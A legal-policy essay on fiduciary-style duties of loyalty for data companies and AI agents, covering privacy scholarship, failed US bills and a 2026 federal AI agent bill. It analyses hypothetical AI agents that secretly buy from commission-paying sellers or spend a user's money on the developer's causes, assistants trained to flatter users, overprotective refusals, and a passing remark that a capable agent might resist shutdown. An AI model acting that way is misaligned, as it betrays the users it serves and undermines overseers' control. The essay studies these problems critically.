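Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, two American privacy scholars, want legislators to write a new duty that borrows from fiduciary law without copying it. They note in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) that full fiduciary duties would protect people most but could make large-scale use of data very costly. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, their reply to critics, favours rules tailored to the imbalance of power between people and platforms.

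*Legislating Data Loyalty* (2022) sets out a model statute. The Cordell Institute (2023) attached the paper to a letter urging the Senate to apply the same approach to companies that build large language models. The statute starts with a general ban on handling data or designing systems in ways that "significantly conflict" with the best interests of the people who trust the company. The ban covers only interests that people expose by using the service. For example, a company could let drug firms advertise in its app, but could not use people's location to help those firms target them in hospital.

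The company may still profit from its users as long as its conduct also serves their interests. Hartzog and Richards cite Langbein for this, and their position has the same weakness as his, because users cannot easily dispute a company's claim that a practice was good for them.

More specific rules, meant to reduce that problem, would cover how companies collect data, personalise services, control outsiders' access to users, persuade users and mediate between them. One rule would forbid a company to take unreasonable advantage of users' failure to understand a service's risks. Another might ban social media companies from using software to read emotions in people's photographs. At a 2020 hearing, Senator Roger Wicker asked one of the two scholars where he could find a working duty of loyalty in privacy law. The scholars' specific rules answer the charge of vagueness better than their general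 ban does.

Data loyalty could also help people sue in federal court. Plaintiffs there must show a concrete injury, which victims of data breaches have struggled to do. Hartzog and Richards argue that disloyalty is itself an injury that courts have long recognised, as *Keech* illustrates. No court has tested this argument on a data loyalty statute, because Congress has not passed one.

With that route blocked, they have looked for loyalty in existing company law. In *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* (Yale Journal of Law and Technology, 2026), Serwin, Richards and colleagues, including Hartzog and Ryan Durrie, argue that Delaware directors already have a duty to oversee how their company uses data. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996, a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central legal risks. If a business cannot operate without personal data, losing the data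 or the right to use it is one of those risks.

There is little precedent for a duty of data loyalty, and Serwin and colleagues acknowledge that no court has expressly recognised one. Shareholders sued Marriott's directors over a data breach and SolarWinds' directors over a cyberattack. Judges dismissed both cases, although the judge in the Marriott case said that cybersecurity deserved the board's attention. Both cases also concerned keeping data safe, which a company can do while still using the data against its customers.

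Directors would owe this duty to the company, so users could not enforce it. But if Congress gave users a right to loyalty, directors would have to manage the risk of violating it. This supports Balkin and Tuch's view that company law would reinforce such a right.

### What became of the bills

More than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act in December 2018, and Pozen said it would write Balkin's scholarship into federal law. The 2019 version would have barred an online company from using identifying data to benefit itself at a user's expense, but only if the use caused foreseeable and material physical or financial harm or was "unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable end user". Its sponsors introduced it again in 2021 and 2023.

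Other bills used "loyalty" for very different duties. The Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act of 2019 applied it to a ban on deceptive and harmful data practices, along with anything else the bill prohibited. A much stricter New York bill from the same year required companies to act in consumers' best interests "without regard to the interests of the entity", which is close to what trust law requires of a trustee.

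The bipartisan American Data Privacy and Protection Act also contained a duty of loyalty. A House committee approved it in 2022, but the full House never voted on it. In 2023 Hartzog and Richards recommended the wording of another bipartisan bill, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, as the best starting point. That bill would have banned data processing and design that "substantially conflicts with the best interests of a person" using a platform.

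None of these bills became law. Serwin and colleagues report that over a dozen states have passed general privacy laws but the United States still has no national one. They also describe heavy lobbying in state legislatures, where technology companies have portrayed data loyalty as radical and hostile to business. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that Balkin's proposal failed because of the nature of platforms, not because of any fault in fiduciary thinking.

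### A paid detour

An example from Balkin and Zittrain helps compare the three positions. They say a $20 payment from a pancake restaurant should not lead Google Maps to send a driver past that restaurant on the "best route" to a meeting. Suppose the fastest route takes 25 minutes and the one past the restaurant takes 31.

For Balkin, this is clearly self-dealing, because the company used the driver's location and destination to earn money at her expense. His position is less clear if both routes take 25 minutes and the payment only breaks the tie. Under the no-profit rule, a trustee would still have to hand over the $20. An information fiduciary might keep it, because it did not use the data against her. But the driver cannot tell a tie from a six-minute detour, which is a good reason to forbid the payment in both cases.

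Khan and Pozen's argument suggests that the law against deceptive trading may already apply when a map company labels a paid-for route "best". They would be more interested in why the company depends on advertisers and whether the driver has another map to switch to. A Techdirt commenter thought competition would solve the problem because people would leave a map that gave bad directions. Another replied that people wouldn't leave if the change was too subtle to notice. The second commenter is right about a detour of a minute or two, so more competition would not be enough unless drivers could compare routes.

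Hartzog and Richards would first apply their general ban. A six-minute detour on the way to a meeting might count as a significant conflict with the driver's interests, but a one-minute detour probably would not. They would, however, consider users' interests collectively, and a one-minute detour for a million drivers wastes almost 17,000 hours. A specific rule that no payment may affect a route would avoid this argument.

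The bills would probably have treated the six-minute detour as follows:

| Bill | What its duty of loyalty forbids | Paid detour |
|---|---|---|
| Data Care Act (2019) | Self-serving use of data that causes material harm, or is unexpected and highly offensive | Probably allowed |
| Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act (2019) | Deceptive or harmful data practices | Forbidden if the app calls the route "best" |
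| New York Privacy Act (2019) | Putting the company's interests before the consumer's | Forbidden |
| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (2023) | Data use or design that substantially conflicts with a person's best interests | Depends on whether six minutes is substantial |

The bill most closely associated with Balkin might have allowed the detour in his own example. A six-minute detour rarely causes a material financial loss, and a judge could find it annoying but not highly offensive.

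### How the company earns its money

A duty of loyalty that banned every conflict of interest would effectively ban platforms, because they have a financial interest in almost all the advice they give. Grimmelmann, in *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, observes that Spotify has different deals with different music companies, and that Google's paid results compete with its unpaid ones. But if the law ignored these conflicts, or accepted a vague disclosure of them, the duty would have no effect.

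A legislator has to check, for each source of income, whether the company earns more by serving its users worse. Suppose a map company charges drivers $3 a month. It does best if they like their routes, although it may still be tempted to make cancelling difficult. If a restaurant pays a flat fee to appear on the map, the company gains nothing by changing anyone's route. If the restaurant pays for each car that passes, every request for a route gives the company a conflict of interest. A legislator could ban the payments per car and allow the other two.

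Social media is harder, because a company that sells advertisements earns more the longer people stay, whether or not they are glad they did. There is some evidence that such a company can lose a valuable source of data and stay in business. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to get users' consent before tracking them across other apps. According to Serwin and colleagues, Meta, which owns Facebook, expected this to cut its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion, and rebuilt its advertising systems to use less data about individuals. But Meta still sold advertisements, so it still gained from keeping people online.

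A legislator can see who pays the company from its accounts, but she may need to read the contracts to learn what the payments are for. She can then estimate how much income the company would keep if it gave up every payment that rewards it for serving users badly. If it would keep most of its income, she can impose a duty of loyalty and list the forbidden payments. If it would keep hardly any, the duty amounts to a ban on the business, and she should decide openly whether users would be better off without the business.

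## Deciding who owes loyalty when an AI system acts for a user

A user tells an AI agent to buy a particular item for less than $500. The agent finds it at one shop for $425 and at another for $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, use this example to describe a harm they think computer scientists had overlooked. The agent bought the right item within the user's limit, so she has no reason to suspect she lost $25.

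An ordinary mistake is easier to notice than disloyalty. In 2025, an early OpenAI agent bought a newspaper reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking first. That was a failure of care, and the reporter learned of it from a credit card alert.

A human buyer who took the seller's deal would have breached the duty of loyalty and had to hand over whatever the seller paid him. Software cannot hand over anything, so if anyone owes the user loyalty, it must be the deployer, which offers her the agent, or the developer, which trained the model inside it, or both.

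### Commercial conflicts in 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that they appear to adults on the free tier and the cheapest paid tier, and help to fund both. Users of the free tier can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. In May OpenAI announced plans to extend the test to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The company promises that advertisements "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that advertisers cannot see conversations. A user cannot check the first promise by reading her own answers, because she never sees what ChatGPT would have told her without the advertiser.

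Amazon has a different conflict because it is a retailer. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent. Since April 2025 it has bought goods that Amazon does not stock from other retailers' websites, without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon folded it into "Alexa for Shopping", which bases its recommendations on a person's shopping history, preferences and audio data. According to the brief, Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. The brief gives reasons why Amazon might want the agent to favour it, but no evidence that the agent does so.

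Other services make their money from commission. Desai and Riedl mention Daydream, an AI shopping service that takes 20 per cent of the sales it brings in. Suppose an agent on those terms had to choose between a shop charging $425 and one charging $450. If only the more expensive shop paid commission, the company would earn $90 by sending the user there and nothing by sending her to the other. Even if both shops paid, the company would earn $5 more from the $450 sale, which would cost the user an extra $25.

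### Why the software cannot owe the duty

The legal definition of an agent covers people, organisations and governments, but not programs. Some scholars would change this. In a book that Desai and Riedl quote, Chopra and White argue that as artificial agents gain more power, the law will have less reason to deny them legal personality.

Genasci Smith and colleagues object that nobody could enforce a duty owed by software, which has no assets to pay a judgment. Desai and Riedl add that companies would use their agents' legal personality to limit their own liability. Air Canada similarly argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot promised a passenger a cheaper fare than the airline's policy allowed. But the tribunal held the airline liable.

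Giving the software its own assets would not help much. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program designed to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Agency law exists largely to control such conflicts.

Kolt argues more broadly that the law's usual methods of controlling agents work poorly on AI. Performance pay and the threat of fines can influence a human agent, but not a program that does not value money. An AI agent may also fail for reasons other than a lack of motivation, such as a task unlike anything in its training.

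Monitoring is also difficult, because people cannot follow thousands of fast decisions, and any AI systems they use to do it may have the same faults. An agent's duty to share its knowledge with the principal is hard to apply as well, because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model knows. A principal can dismiss a human agent, but stopping an AI agent in the middle of important work may be expensive, and a capable agent might resist being switched off.

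Much of this supports holding companies responsible. In the shopping example, the company gains from the seller's deal, not the software, and a company responds to fines and to orders to give up its profits. The monitoring problem remains, but Kolt also notes that developers can make AI agents keep detailed records of what they do, which few human agents would tolerate. He suggests adapting Richards and Hartzog's rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, so that the agent would have to explain how its actions served the user. If courts applied the presumption to the company, the company would have to explain the $450 purchase from its own records, and the user would not have to prove a secret deal.

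### Judging conduct without intentions

A company might reply that it never intended the agent to favour anyone, and that the agent has no intentions at all. Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that much of the law, including criminal law, copyright and free speech law, makes liability depend on intent. They warn that if courts applied those rules to AI unchanged, people could escape liability by acting through a program.

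One proposal is to use objective standards, which measure conduct against what the law requires, regardless of anyone's state of mind. It treats the people who design, deploy and use AI as the real parties in any dispute. When an AI system does a fiduciary's work, the objective standard could be a fiduciary one.

This is a smaller change for fiduciary law than for criminal law, because the no-further-inquiry rule already excludes evidence of motive. A court could likewise judge the $450 purchase by asking whether the company had an undisclosed interest in the choice of seller. This approach fits less well with Galoob and Leib's theory that loyalty depends partly on how a fiduciary deliberates. Under their theory, a program that always picked the best offer might still not be loyal, but a shopper has little reason to mind as long as the company behind the program owes the shopper a duty of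 loyalty.

Marks objects on more practical grounds that Ayres and Balkin assume a fiduciary standard applies in some cases without explaining how a court would identify those cases.

### Whether courts can find the duty now

The idea that AI should be loyal to its users predates current AI agents. In 2020 Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner proposed "AI loyalty" as a design principle under which, as Kolt describes it, systems should put their users' interests ahead of other people's. In a later essay they pointed out that a company can copy a trained AI system, unlike a human adviser, as often as it likes and have it deal with billions of people. A slight bias that would be trivial in one estate agent could therefore do the public a great deal of harm. But a design principle binds only those who adopt it, and lawyers now disagree about whether the law already requires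 something similar.

William Marks thinks fiduciary law can apply to AI companies, although it never fitted social media platforms, whose users had not delegated anything definite to them. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, which invites the kind of delegation and trust that the platforms lacked. American courts have long decided from the facts whether an unfamiliar relationship is fiduciary, and Marks sees no need to wait for legislation. He thinks courts should look at how the company designed and markets the system, what the system tells users about itself, and how people actually rely on it.

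On Marks's account, a chatbot can create the duty by what it says in conversation, for example by assuring a user that it is looking after her interests, which has no parallel in older technology. Marks places responsibility on the deployer, because it made the system available to the user. The deployer owes loyalty only within the scope of what the system took on, and does not become her doctor or lawyer. It could not use standard terms of service to avoid this duty. Marks also recognises a spectrum, from systems sold as substitutes for a professional to systems that users trust with matters the company never mentioned, where the case for a duty is much weaker.

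Genasci Smith and colleagues disagree about the role of the courts, arguing that an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent and that a user does not control the company that supplies her software. They therefore treat agency law as a template and want Congress to impose the duty by statute, with four specific obligations. The duty would bind both developers and deployers, but only when an AI agent acts with delegated authority on a user's behalf.

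Their argument counts against agency but not against every fiduciary relationship, because a beneficiary does not control her trustee, and the client in *Burdett* did not control her investment adviser. Marks relies on cases of that kind. The brief concedes that a company that offers to make transactions for a user is in a similar position to a traditional agent.

*Hopcraft* shows how an English court might treat such a claim. Unlike the car dealers in that case, a shopping agent with a stored card can commit its user to a purchase. If it is funded by a monthly subscription, it also has nothing else to sell, so its service makes little sense unless it puts the user first.

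Amazon could argue that everyone knows it is a shop. That is a good defence when its agent recommends something from Amazon's own warehouse, but a weaker one when the agent buys from another retailer, because Amazon is then not the seller and seems to be acting for the shopper.

Marks therefore has the better legal argument, at least for agents that can spend a user's money. But courts would have to judge each service on its facts after something had gone wrong, and they have been slow to take the equivalent step for companies that hold personal data. A statute gives companies a clearer answer in advance about whether they may accept a seller's commission.

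### Lange's argument from design

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the fullest account of why the duty should exist. He observes that most work on the ethics of AI assistants considers only the user and the assistant. He adds the developer, which chose every feature of the assistant and can change any of them. An assistant may behave well towards its user today while the developer ignores her interests when deciding what next month's version will do.

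He identifies three features of the relationship between developers and users. Developers exercise continuing discretion over things that matter to users, including their mental health, their time and their ability to make decisions. Users cannot protect themselves because they cannot see the training data or the tests. They also come to depend on the assistant as they tell it more about themselves and adapt it to their work.

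Lange accepts that these features are not enough, since employers have discretion over their employees' welfare and are not their fiduciaries. He argues that the relationship becomes fiduciary when one party undertakes to act in the other's interest and the other reasonably relies on that undertaking. The developer gives this undertaking by designing an assistant that is attentive, constant and apparently concerned for the user, which invites her to rely on it. Lange holds that such an undertaking can bind a company even if the contract disclaims it.

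Three things show how strong the undertaking is:

- what the company built the system for, since a companion invites more reliance than a tool for a single task;
- how much personal information and customisation it encourages;
- how long it expects people to go on using it.

A service cannot partly cross the threshold. Once it crosses, the developer owes duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour, which become more demanding as the undertaking gets stronger. Lange thinks a general assistant crosses the threshold if someone uses it for months, gives it standing instructions and trusts it with personal details.

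Lange agrees with *Hopcraft* that the undertaking is decisive, but an attentive manner is weak evidence of one. Good salespeople are attentive too, and Mr Wrench's dealers explicitly told him that they would get him the best rate or terms. Lange's argument is more convincing when it rests on reliance built up over months.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, relies more heavily on the system's manner. He argues that responsibilities arise when designers make a system behave like a human adviser, and that these can fall on the companies that design and deploy it. A company could respond by making its shopping agent curt and mechanical, but the agent could still buy the $450 item.

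Lange and the Stanford brief would also protect different people. Someone who confides in a companion app every night for a year has a strong claim under Lange's test, but she may have none under the brief's because the app never spends her money or signs anything for her. Someone who uses a shopping agent once has a strong claim under the brief's test because she gave it authority to act for her, but she may have none under Lange's because she has no extended relationship with it. The $425 example may therefore fall outside Lange's theory unless the buyer is a regular user. A legislator who wants to cover both people needs two grounds for the duty, delegated authority and cultivated reliance.

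### Why correcting the answers is not enough

Lange's main example of disloyalty is a developer that trains its assistant to keep people talking. Companies commonly train models with human feedback, which makes the kinds of answer that people rate highly more likely. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so the models learn to flatter, whatever the company's business model. A company whose revenue depends on keeping users also has a financial reason to leave the flattery in place.

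He distinguishes three kinds of measurement a developer might train on. Signals that track whether users benefited create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to benefit, so relying on them is at first a question of care. It becomes a question of loyalty if the developer knows the ratings mislead and does nothing because correcting them would reduce use. Measures of retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start, because they tie the developer's judgement to its own income.

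Suppose the developer notices the flattery and trains the model to disagree more often. Lange argues that this may improve the answers but does not remove the developer's conflict of interest. The developer still earns more when people stay longer, still controls the features that affect them, and will make its next decision under the same temptation.

According to Lange, fiduciary practice deals with conflicts in a fixed order. The fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if possible. If she cannot, she must neutralise it so that it cannot affect her judgement. If she can do neither, she must stop the activity that creates it.

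For the shopping agent, elimination would mean refusing the seller's deal. Neutralisation might mean keeping the deal but preventing the agent, and the people who train it, from knowing which sellers pay. If the company could not do that reliably, it would have to stop the agent from choosing between sellers that pay it and sellers that do not. Correcting the agent so that it bought the $425 item this time would satisfy none of the three.

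For assistants in general, Lange proposes four measures:

- separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that make design choices affecting users;
- independent reviews of training and testing;
- records of the reasons for each decision;
- a named person or body that answers for those decisions.

He acknowledges that all four only neutralise the conflict, and that this is harder than in other professions. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but a commercial assistant may have learned to pursue a measure of engagement along with its other goals. Engineers struggle to separate them. Lange concludes that if they fail, the conflicted activity must stop. The developer would not have to close the service, since it could stop training on measures of retention and keep selling subscriptions.

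Lange writes that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty whether or not it harms anyone, but also that loyalty does not require commercial interest to be absent. The two statements are consistent only if a properly neutralised conflict no longer counts as a breach. Loyalty then depends heavily on the four measures for neutralising conflicts, and a company could set up separate teams and an audit trail while its chief executive went on rewarding everyone for growth. Lange lists this as a risk of his own proposal.

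Correcting outputs also has some merit. Nobody can ask a human trustee to make the same decision a thousand times with and without a bribe, but a tester can do roughly that with software. Good test results would be better evidence of fair treatment than a court usually gets. However, they would apply only to the version tested, and the company could release another the following week, so Lange's point about the next decision still holds.

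The same reasoning applies to advertising in chatbots. OpenAI has promised that advertisers will not influence the chatbot's answers. Even if it keeps that promise, it now shares the social networks' interest in keeping people online. On Lange's account, OpenAI would have to show both that advertisers do not influence what the model tells people and that this interest does not influence how it trains the model.

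### When one system serves several people

A human agent normally knows who his principal is, but an AI agent may receive instructions from the company that trained it, the business that offers it and the person using it. The business usually gives its instructions in a system prompt, which is text that the model receives with the user's request but that the user does not see.

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in its Model Spec. According to Riedl and Desai, the February 2025 version set out a "chain of command", with the platform's instructions first, then those of the business building on the model, then the user's, and finally the remaining guidelines. In one example, a shop used the system prompt to instruct its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own goods. When a customer asked for a competitor's product, the approved answer was to decline and offer to describe something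 similar that the shop sold.

That answer isn't disloyal, because the assistant works for the shop, and a customer who talks to it on the shop's website can see that. Desai and Riedl worry that the same order of priority would apply to an agent that a platform offered as the customer's own buyer. A hidden instruction to prefer certain sellers would then override her request for the best price. An order of priority therefore doesn't settle whom an agent serves, and users also need a rule about what a business may do with its higher priority. The rule might let a business limit the agent to groceries, for example, but not make the agent hide a cheaper offer from someone it claims to represent.

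Some conflicts arise even when every instruction is honest. Kolt imagines two customers' agents haggling over a price when the same company built and runs both agents. A human agent could ask both sides to consent, but Kolt thinks seeking specific consent from the millions of users of a popular system would be hopeless. The company could at least keep the two customers' information apart and promise that neither agent can learn the other customer's price limit. It would also need to have no stake in the price, so it could not take a commission on the sale.

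Kolt goes further and doubts that single-minded loyalty to users is the right goal. An agent that cared only about its user might buy from a supplier that does terrible environmental damage, or collude with other sellers' agents to raise prices. He would like agents to consider a wider range of interests. But a developer could then excuse disloyalty to the user by citing one of those other interests. A company that had sent the user to the $450 shop could say it was supporting a valuable local business. Laws that apply to everyone can protect outsiders without weakening the duty to the user. Fiduciary law already works this way, since a client cannot order her solicitor to commit fraud.

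Outsiders also benefit from knowing whom an agent represents. Under agency law, someone who makes a contract without revealing that he acts for a principal can be personally liable on it. Riedl and Desai apply this to programs that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. The restaurant cannot tell such a program from one working for a regular customer, and if nobody turns up it may have nobody to charge. Riedl and Desai would train agents to disclose that they are AI and for whom they act. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity, an AI search company, to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon, which had sued partly because the agent hid what it was. A loyal agent would not have to hide, although its user might lose access to shops that prefer to deal with their own agents.

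### Whether a developer's own values can be disloyal

Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants a phonograph for less than $500, and two sellers offer identical ones. The agent buys the more expensive one because its seller has promised to help end cruelty to animals, a cause that fits the values in the agent's training. Although nobody has paid the developer, Riedl and Desai think it has put its own idea of harmlessness ahead of loyalty, and that a human agent who did this would be in breach.

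They are right about the phonograph. The user may care about animals too, but she did not ask the agent to spend her money on them, and she does not know that it has. Their proposed rule is more doubtful. In 2025 they wrote that an agent should be loyal to its user except where her instructions break the law. Read literally, this would require the agent to help with anything harmful but legal. In a later article, they more cautiously call for loyalty that keeps the existing protections against harm to society.

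It is better to distinguish refusing a task from secretly doing it differently. If an agent declines to buy something because its developer considers the product dangerous, the user knows it has refused, keeps her money and can go elsewhere. Similarly, a solicitor who turns down a case has not been disloyal to the person who brought it. But an agent that accepts the task and then uses her money for another purpose has exceeded what she authorised.

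An agent can be open about refusing and still be disloyal. This would be true of an agent that refused to buy from its owner's competitors "for security reasons" when the real reason was commercial. Lange similarly argues that a developer may justify an update on safety grounds only if safety is its actual reason. An agent may also be too protective. Erickson considers a user who wants advice about vaping, which is lawful but probably bad for her. He would have the system warn her but still provide the information, and refuse only in egregious cases. He suggests weighing how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it would fall on the user or someone else.

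Lange argues that developers have wide freedom in designing a new assistant's character, because users choose the assistant as it is, but less freedom to change that character later. Suppose a developer decides that people would be better off with an assistant that resists their requests more often, and overrides the settings some of them had chosen. It expects to lose money and announces the change in advance. Lange finds no breach of loyalty, care or candour, but he does find a breach of good faith, because the users never authorised the developer to decide what was good for them.

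If the phonograph agent had favoured humane sellers from launch, the preference itself would not be wrong by this reasoning. The duty of candour would still require the developer to tell users about it. Letting each user turn the preference on or off would be better still, since some would gladly pay $25 more.

### Financial advice

Money management is the easiest place to assign the duty, because many financial advisers already owe one. A firm that has undertaken to act in its clients' interests cannot sensibly claim that the duty ends because a program now writes the advice. For years, firms have used "robo-advisers", programs that choose investments based on a client's answers to set questions. In a paper posted in November 2026, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compare these with large language models and consider how each meets the duties of care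 and loyalty. Their research agenda includes software modules that check compliance and standards that regulators help to design, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026).

Conflicts of interest are harder to find in language models than in robo-advisers. If a robo-adviser puts too many clients into its owner's funds, an examiner can look for the rule that does it. A language model might describe those funds slightly more favorably than others across many conversations, without a written rule that an examiner could find.

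A general chatbot is a harder case, because a saver might ask it whether to move her pension even though the company never offered financial advice. Under Marks's test, the answer would depend on how the company presented the chatbot and how the chatbot replied. If the chatbot told her to ask a qualified adviser, the company has probably not undertaken to act for her. If it asked about her savings, recommended a fund and offered to make the transfer, the company would struggle to deny that it was acting for her.

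### Dividing the duty between deployer and developer

Marks puts the duty on the deployer, and Genasci Smith and colleagues put it on both companies. Lange speaks of developers, but explains that the duties follow control. Whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, whoever controls monitoring and updates owes care and good faith, and companies that share control share the duties. The results for a shopping agent would be roughly these:

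| How the conflict arises | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction tells the agent to prefer sellers that pay commission | Deployer |
| Training has made the model favour the developer's own products | Developer |
| The deployer retrains the developer's model on sales data, and it learns to recommend dearer goods | Deployer |
| An update to the underlying model changes which sellers it favours | Developer, and the deployer if it noticed and did nothing |

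The companies can fairly divide the final cost according to what each controlled, but control is a poor test of whom the user may sue. She sees a $450 purchase and cannot tell whether a prompt or the model's training caused it. If she had to identify the responsible company before suing, each could blame the other, and both have better evidence than she does.

The deployer should owe the user loyalty for the whole service because it made her the offer, it took her money or attention, and she knows its name. It can also choose between models and require the developer to promise by contract that the model does not favor particular sellers.

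A duty of loyalty on the company that deploys the agent would not be enough by itself. A small travel company that builds its agent on a large developer's model has little bargaining power and no means of inspecting the training, and it might go bankrupt if a court held it liable for a million bookings. So the developer should also owe users a direct duty, limited to what it controls. It would be liable if its own training had made the agent prefer one hotel chain, but not if the travel company had secretly instructed the agent to do so. The developer should have to produce the training records when a user or deployer has reasonable grounds to suspect that the training created the preference.

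## Writing the duty into law and enforcing it

On 21 July 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced a federal bill that would require AI agents to be loyal to their users. The bill, S. 5051, is called the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. The Congressional Record (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor.

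Besides imposing a duty of loyalty, the bill would make the largest online platforms admit agents that users bring with them, so a shopper could send her own agent to Amazon instead of relying on Amazon's. The two requirements depend on each other, because nobody should give an unknown program free access to her accounts. Sen. Mark Warner's office writes in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) that an agent that can use someone's email and credit cards "must behave in a fiduciary-like manner".

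Warner had published a discussion draft for comment on 29 June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which analysed the bill after its introduction, describes the same main duties, registry and penalties as those in the draft.

### The duties, clause by clause

The bill calls the software a "custodial user agent", meaning a program that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on her behalf, within a limited scope and with a right to withdraw. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The bill would not cover an agent that only books rooms through small hotels' own websites, however much authority its user had given it.

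The central clause of the June draft, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), forbids an agent to act in any way that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". It also forbids reasonably foreseeable harm to the user and anything inconsistent with her directions or reasonable expectations. The agent in the earlier example paid $450 for an item on sale elsewhere for $425 because its company had a deal with the seller. The user lost $25 and would not have expected the purchase, so the agent broke the clause even if nobody could prove why it chose that shop.

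Read literally, the ban on self-dealing does not cover the provider. It applies only to the "custodial user agent", which is software and cannot gain anything, while the commission goes to the provider. A court would probably read the phrase to include the provider, since the ban would otherwise be almost useless, but a company facing a large fine would dispute that reading. Adding "or its provider, or anyone who pays them" would prevent the dispute.

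The clause is also more lenient than trust law. A trustee must hand over an unauthorised commission even if the beneficiary lost nothing. Under the bill, if two shops both charge $425 and the agent picks the one that pays a commission, the company may be able to keep it. The drafters seem to have intended this. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a guide to the June draft from Sen. Mark Warner's office, says providers might earn money from affiliate links, which pay a commission on purchases, provided the agent does not put its own interests above the consumer's. This standard is close to Langbein's best-interest test and shares its weakness.

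An agent may collect, use and share a user's data only as far as the delegated service reasonably requires. It may not use the data for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale "or any other secondary commercial purpose". If a user has bad knees, for example, the agent could tell a hotel that she needs a ground-floor room, but could not add her to a marketing list of people with that condition.

It is unclear whether providers could sell contextual advertising, which does not depend on tracking people. The drafters' guide suggests they could. But an agent that shows someone an advertisement for suitcases because she has just asked for a flight to Lisbon is using her request to advertise, and the request is probably user data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would write the regulations, would have to resolve this.

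The agent must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, unless she has told it to delete them. In the shopping example, she would find the $450 purchase, which she already knew about, but the clause does not require a record of the $425 offer or the seller's payment. A drafter who wants the records to expose disloyalty should require both. The deletion exception also needs a safeguard, because a company could prompt users to clear their history every month.

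Under the June draft, an agent may not pass its authority to another company's agent or AI system unless the user has specifically agreed and can withdraw her agreement. Whoever receives the authority must owe her the same duties. A company therefore could not accept a booking, hand it to an affiliate that owed the user no such duties, and let the affiliate collect the commission.

The clause is harder to apply to the model inside an agent. Suppose a small travel firm sends every user request to a large developer's model. If that counts as passing on the user's authority, the developer must be loyal to the user too. The developer may owe the user nothing under the bill if the model is only a tool, because the bill places responsibility on whoever "operates or offers" the agent. The draft should say whether sending requests to a model passes on the user's authority.

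Providers must take reasonable measures to keep their agents within these duties. They are also responsible for any "pattern or practice" of violations, so a company would probably be punished for thousands of similar bad bookings but not for one.

Finally, no contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" can waive or limit the duties. Warner has sided with those who think that parts of the duty of loyalty should be mandatory. His bill is stricter than agency law because even informed consent to a specific conflict would not count. This protects people who click "agree" without reading, but it also stops someone from knowingly accepting a free AI agent that profiles her. The Department of Labor can grant exemptions under ERISA, but the June draft gives the FTC no clear power to do so.

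### Registration, certificates and fines

Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the platforms' new interfaces. The drafters' guide says this would keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as Cambridge Analytica's "This Is Your Digital Life", which collected data from Facebook users. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke its duties.

The June draft allows the FTC to accept a company's own statement that it complies. The FTC or a certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not specify whether companies may operate in the meantime. If they may, a dishonest one could do business for nearly six months before anyone examined its registration. Someone who runs an agent only for herself would also have to register, which seems pointless as a way to ensure loyalty.

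Some agents could avoid the system. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that take over a user's browser and appear to the platform to be the user. Such an agent doesn't need the special interface, so its provider has much less reason to register. The bill also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or develop standards for checking an agent's identity and authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that the bill wouldn't require registered companies to adopt these standards, and they propose making compliance a condition of registration.

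Under the bill, the FTC could recognise independent bodies to certify agents. A certificate would create a rebuttable presumption that the company complies with its duties, so the FTC would have to produce evidence to overcome it. By contrast, *Cunningham* and Kolt's proposed presumption of disloyalty both leave the defendant to justify its conduct. The bill's presumption is reasonable for data security, because a certifier can inspect the safeguards. It is much harder to justify for loyalty, where the crucial evidence may be a contract that the certifier never saw.

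The draft disqualifies any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. But a certifier could get a third of its revenue from each of three providers and still qualify, even though it could not afford to lose any of them.

A violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. When setting a fine, the FTC would have to treat each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty was $53,088 per violation in 2025, so a breach affecting two million users could in theory cost over $106 billion. No court would award that, but the FTC could ask for a modest sum per user and still seek a substantial penalty.

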